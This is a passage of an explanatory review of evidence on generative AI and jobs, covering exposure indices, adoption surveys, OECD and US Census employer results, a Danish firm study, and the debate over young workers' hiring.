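Two other criticisms apply to the 2024 report. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) object that researchers keep using the 2023 scores for policy questions that a fixed set of scores cannot answer, even though AI has changed since then. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises the use of American task lists and the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same things. That assumption is a weakness in a regional comparison, because an accountant in rural Romania may do quite different work from one in London. The 2025 paper bases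 its index on British workers' reports of which tasks matter in their jobs.

### From exposure to use

Even a perfect exposure score would not show whether people use the technology. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) compares exposure with use, drawing on a 2024 survey that interviewed about 36,600 workers face to face in 35 European countries. Of these workers, 12% used generative AI at work. The share ranged from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of occupations to nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Exposure is therefore a good guide to who uses AI, but most workers in the most exposed occupations did not yet use it.

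Women were less likely to use AI (9.7%, compared with 13.8% of men), and the gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations. The OECD's finding that women are more exposed therefore does not mean that AI is changing their work sooner. In exposed occupations, graduates and employees with more say in workplace decisions were also more likely to use AI. The result on workplace decisions fits Broecke's case for consulting workers, although firms that consult their staff may differ in other ways. Henseke found no clear effect of AI use on whether workers reported losing old tasks or gaining new ones.

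These results date from 2024, and use of generative AI has grown quickly since. Henseke cites surveys in which the share of US workers using it in their jobs rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. The exposure scores could not have predicted that rise, because the OECD gives no date for its "near future" and a high score is consistent with a firm buying the software next month or in ten years.

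Exposure ratings can help measure how fast AI's abilities improve if researchers repeat the same ratings every year. The OECD designed its 2026 index so that it could be updated this way. Measuring how fast workers adopt AI requires separate evidence. Henseke gave an office clerk in Bosnia and Herzegovina the same exposure score as one in Luxembourg, but under 3% of all workers in Bosnia and Herzegovina used generative AI, compared with about a quarter in Luxembourg.

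## 2025 and 2026: what has happened to jobs

By late 2026 researchers had more direct evidence on employment than exposure scores or adoption rates. It included a second round of the OECD AI surveys, US payroll records and a Danish study that followed firms month by month after they adopted AI. Nearly all of it suggests there have been no widespread job losses so far. Researchers now disagree mainly about how much AI has to do with young people finding it harder to start a career.

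### The 2026 OECD surveys

For the new round, the OECD surveyed over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers. It published the employment results on 1 December 2026 in a policy brief, *The employment impact of AI*. The OECD found no widespread displacement, and few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts. But AI appeared to pose a larger risk to early-career and low-skilled workers, and to those at large employers.

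*ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports the main figures from the preliminary results. The percentages refer to different groups, so the table shows who each one covers.

| Answer | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Increased staff over the past year | 39% | Employers using AI |
| Cut staff over the past year, for any reason | 11% | Employers using AI |
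| Cut staff over the past year, for any reason | 12% | Other employers |
| Expect AI to have no effect on staff numbers in the coming year | 71% | Employers using AI |
| Beginners were hit harder than experienced staff | 47% | Firms that linked cuts to AI |
| Paused hiring only | 38% | Firms that linked cuts to AI |
| Dismissed staff only | 28% | Firms that linked cuts to AI |
| Did both | 31% | Firms that linked cuts to AI |
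| Know of AI-related cuts at their employer | 8% | Workers |
| Seriously fear losing their job to AI within a year | 16% | Workers |

Employers using AI were about as likely to have cut staff as other employers. That is reassuring, though firms that can afford new software may have been doing well anyway. The percentages are also shares of firms, not of jobs. If 39 small firms hire two people each while 11 firms cut staff, including a bank that sheds 500, more than three times as many firms grow as shrink, but over 400 jobs are lost on balance. Since the OECD sees a greater risk at large employers, the share of firms that grew may overstate how well employment has held up.

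Broecke argues that firms prefer to wait for people to leave. The 2022 survey could not test this, but the answers about how firms made their cuts offer some evidence. In 2026, 69% of the firms that linked cuts to AI had paused hiring, with or without dismissals, which fits Broecke's argument. But 59% had dismissed people, so current staff are not well protected either once a firm cuts jobs because of AI.

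These results are not comparable with those from 2022, when 25% of firms using AI said that it had reduced their headcount. That figure covers only reductions that firms attributed to AI, whereas the 11% in the new survey covers cuts of any kind over one year. The 2022 survey was also limited to manufacturing and finance, and two of its seven countries, Canada and France, did not take part in the new one. Workers' fears are not comparable either, because the earlier question was about the next ten years and the new one is about the next twelve months. A proper comparison would need answers to the same question from manufacturing and finance only, in the five countries that took part in both surveys (Austria, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States).

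The OECD counts 14 participating countries in its summary of the brief but lists 13 on its survey page, and Kommersant also gives 13. In Belgium and Poland the survey covered only workers, so if the OECD's list of 13 is complete, the employers' answers come from 11 countries.

### What other firms report

The US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. The economist Tabarrok (2026) compared the answers in *AI and Employment*. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of businesses reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Small and large firms gave similar answers. The information sector was the only one in which fewer than 92% reported no change.

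AI use spread over the same period. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses told the Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did. The figure then jumped to about 18%, but only because the Bureau began asking about use in any part of the business. Broecke gave low adoption as one of two explanations for the lack of job losses, and that explanation becomes weaker each year as more businesses use AI.

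Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. One possible reason is that use was still light. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

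The same executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. In a country with 10 million workers, that would mean about 23,000 fewer jobs a year, too few to stand out in the national total. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Neither forecast includes companies that do not exist yet, and executives have no particular expertise in predicting what AI will be able to do in 2029.

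Surveys of workers suggest small effects too. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a US poll of 1,250 employed adults, in which about 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 6% had found a job that AI had created. Because the poll covered only employed people, the 3% excludes anyone who lost a job to AI and was still out of work.

### The Danish evidence

All these surveys depend on managers knowing how AI has affected their staff numbers and being willing to say so. A manager who never advertises a post may not think of AI as the reason. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), three economists at Denmark's central bank, avoided this problem in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*. They used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, then followed those firms' employment through a register of every monthly wage payment.

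Firms that adopt AI are larger than others and employ more people in exposed occupations, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. Bonin and colleagues compared each firm's employment with the path it had been on, then measured how much further adopters fell behind their paths than non-adopters did. The gap was 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. A firm can fall behind its path while still growing. For example, a firm on course to grow from 50 people to 60 would be 10% behind if it reached only 54.

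The whole gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in others. Wages did not change.

This is the best support so far for Broecke's view that job losses would appear slowly and through reduced hiring. The adopters that fell behind employ too few people to affect Denmark's total employment. Industries exposed to AI did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption.

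The result is not conclusive. A small firm might adopt AI at the end of a growth spurt, and would then have fallen behind its earlier path even without AI. But that explanation would also have to account for why the gap is so much wider in exposed occupations than elsewhere. The role of firm size is less clear. The OECD's brief puts the greater risk at large employers, the Danish study finds the effect only in smaller ones, and the US Census answers hardly vary with size.

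### Why national totals look healthy

The OECD's *Economic Outlook* of June 2026 found "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from firms' adoption of AI at the industry level (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Over the year to April 2026, vacancies in the most exposed industries rose more than in other industries in most economies, and businesses were short of workers with digital skills. However, industry totals can hide changes in who gets hired. If a bank advertises for ten data engineers and stops taking on eight trainee analysts, it has more vacancies than before but fewer openings for trainees.

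The OECD's *Employment Outlook* (2026) put the average employment rate at a record 72.1% in the first quarter of the year. In chapter 1, the OECD attributes about two-thirds of the rise since early 2024 to people aged 55 to 64 and one-third to those aged 25 to 54. The employment rate of 15- to 24-year-olds fell.

A hiring freeze can produce this kind of split without any dismissals. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, or 4,400 in all, and its employers hire nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%, from 400 to 300. The occupation as a whole loses only the 100 people who retire, just over 2% of its workers. If it makes up 5% of national employment, the national total falls by about 0.1%, which modest growth elsewhere would offset.

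The freeze in this example could be due to AI, high interest rates or a bad year for exports. A sharp fall in young workers' employment therefore shows that hiring has slowed, but not why.

### The dispute over young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is at least partly responsible comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable.

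The 16% is a relative decline that allows for shocks to each firm. Suppose the number of young workers at a company falls from 100 to 80 in exposed jobs and from 100 to 95 in other jobs. The fall to 95 roughly reflects the effect of the company's general troubles on its young workers. Exposed employment might otherwise have been 95 too, so its relative decline is about 16%, although the actual fall was 20%.

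In the *Employment Outlook*, the OECD measured the gap between the unemployment rate of young people who had recently left education and that of the working-age population. For young graduates, the gap had been widening since before the pandemic in Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States. LinkedIn data on hiring of AI specialists suggested that firms began using large language models intensively between mid-2023 and early 2024. If AI were the main cause, the gap should have started to widen faster around then, but the OECD saw no such acceleration in any of these places.

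For young people without a degree, the gap began to widen in the United States around early 2024, which could fit an effect of AI, but it narrowed in Australia from mid-2024 and stayed roughly flat in Canada and the euro area. The OECD also compared online job advertisements for the occupations most and least exposed to AI and found no break at the end of 2023. The same was true of junior posts in the United States.

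Stéphane Carcillo, who heads the OECD's work on jobs and income, made this argument publicly in an August 2026 video, saying that the job market for young people began to worsen before large language models.

Carcillo's point about timing is a good reason not to blame AI for the whole trend, but a weaker reason to conclude that AI has added nothing since. A gradual effect would not produce a sharp turn, especially in figures that the OECD averaged over four quarters. Hiring of AI specialists is also a rough guide to when ordinary staff began using chatbots. The software identified junior advertisements only from their wording, so it missed many entry-level jobs. The OECD calls its conclusion preliminary and accepts that the averages may hide large effects in particular occupations.

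The two sets of findings also conflict less than the headlines suggest, because they measure different things. If a graduate cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead, Brynjolfsson's payroll data show one fewer programmer, but the OECD counts the graduate as employed, so the unemployment gap does not widen. The OECD also groups all young graduates together, including both nurses and programmers, which would dilute an effect confined to a few occupations.

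A more serious disagreement is over whether what looks like an effect of AI may be an ordinary economic slowdown. The OECD argues that jobs exposed to AI are concentrated in sectors such as information, finance and professional services, which reduce hiring quickly when borrowing becomes expensive or the outlook is uncertain. Employers in a downturn cut back on beginners first, and technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic.

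Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. Their result holds when they leave out technology firms, and their method controls for any shock that affects all of a firm's young staff equally. It does not control for a firm's decision to cut junior analysts before junior receptionists because money is tight. But the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assists the worker, and there is no obvious reason why high interest rates would hit those occupations harder.

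The OECD cites Broecke's own 2024 review of offshoring to support an explanation other than AI for the long rise in graduate unemployment. The review covers studies of firms that use digital technology to move office work abroad. Offshoring would threaten many of the same desk jobs as AI, and it began earlier. It explains the American payroll results less convincingly, because they hold even without the occupations that people can do remotely, which are the easiest to send abroad.

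Evidence from Germany and Ireland also suggests that AI affects newcomers to the labour market first. In *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, Ketheeswaran (2026) reports no general decline in German employment due to AI, but does report a negative effect on younger workers that is growing, though still small compared with the effects of the business cycle. According to an Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo, AI has so far changed hiring and entry more than it has displaced existing workers.

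Some causes are specific to one country. The OECD suggests that a record rise in non-permanent residents in Canada in 2023 may have played a part there, because it brought many more young people into the labour market.

AI has probably reduced hiring for some jobs exposed to it, at least in Denmark and the United States, but it has probably not caused most of the difficulties that young people face. The Danish study is the strongest evidence because it identifies which firms adopted AI, whereas the American study relies on which occupations are exposed.

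### Whether governments were ready

In 2023 Broecke and two colleagues asked for little on job losses beyond close monitoring. More than three years later, the European Union still had no body dedicated to that monitoring. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, propose a unit in the European Commission's employment department, modelled on the United Kingdom's AI Economics Institute. The unit would publish live figures instead of occasional reports.

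Participants at a workshop in Brussels chose four things to track: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in how firms organise themselves because of AI, and workers' share of national income. Junior vacancies are probably the most useful early warning, since the evidence so far suggests that hiring changes first. Workers' share of income moves slowly and for many reasons. Goodger and Wierzbicka also want researchers to have a legal right to usage data from AI companies, because firms' own reports of adoption are unreliable. The two business surveys support their point, since one put adoption at 18% and the other at 69%.

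Employment law had also been changing, for other reasons. According to the OECD, most reforms of employment protection since the start of the decade had made dismissal rules for permanent staff more uniform or tightened the rules on temporary contracts. Stricter rules on temporary work may help young people, who often hold such contracts and lose them first in a slowdown. But dismissal laws do not help graduates find work when employers don't advertise vacancies.

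In the 2026 *Employment Outlook*, the OECD recommended unemployment benefits, help for jobseekers and collective bargaining. Broecke's 2023 list had not included income support. The OECD justified income support mainly by economic uncertainty and high energy prices, and called for further monitoring of large language models.
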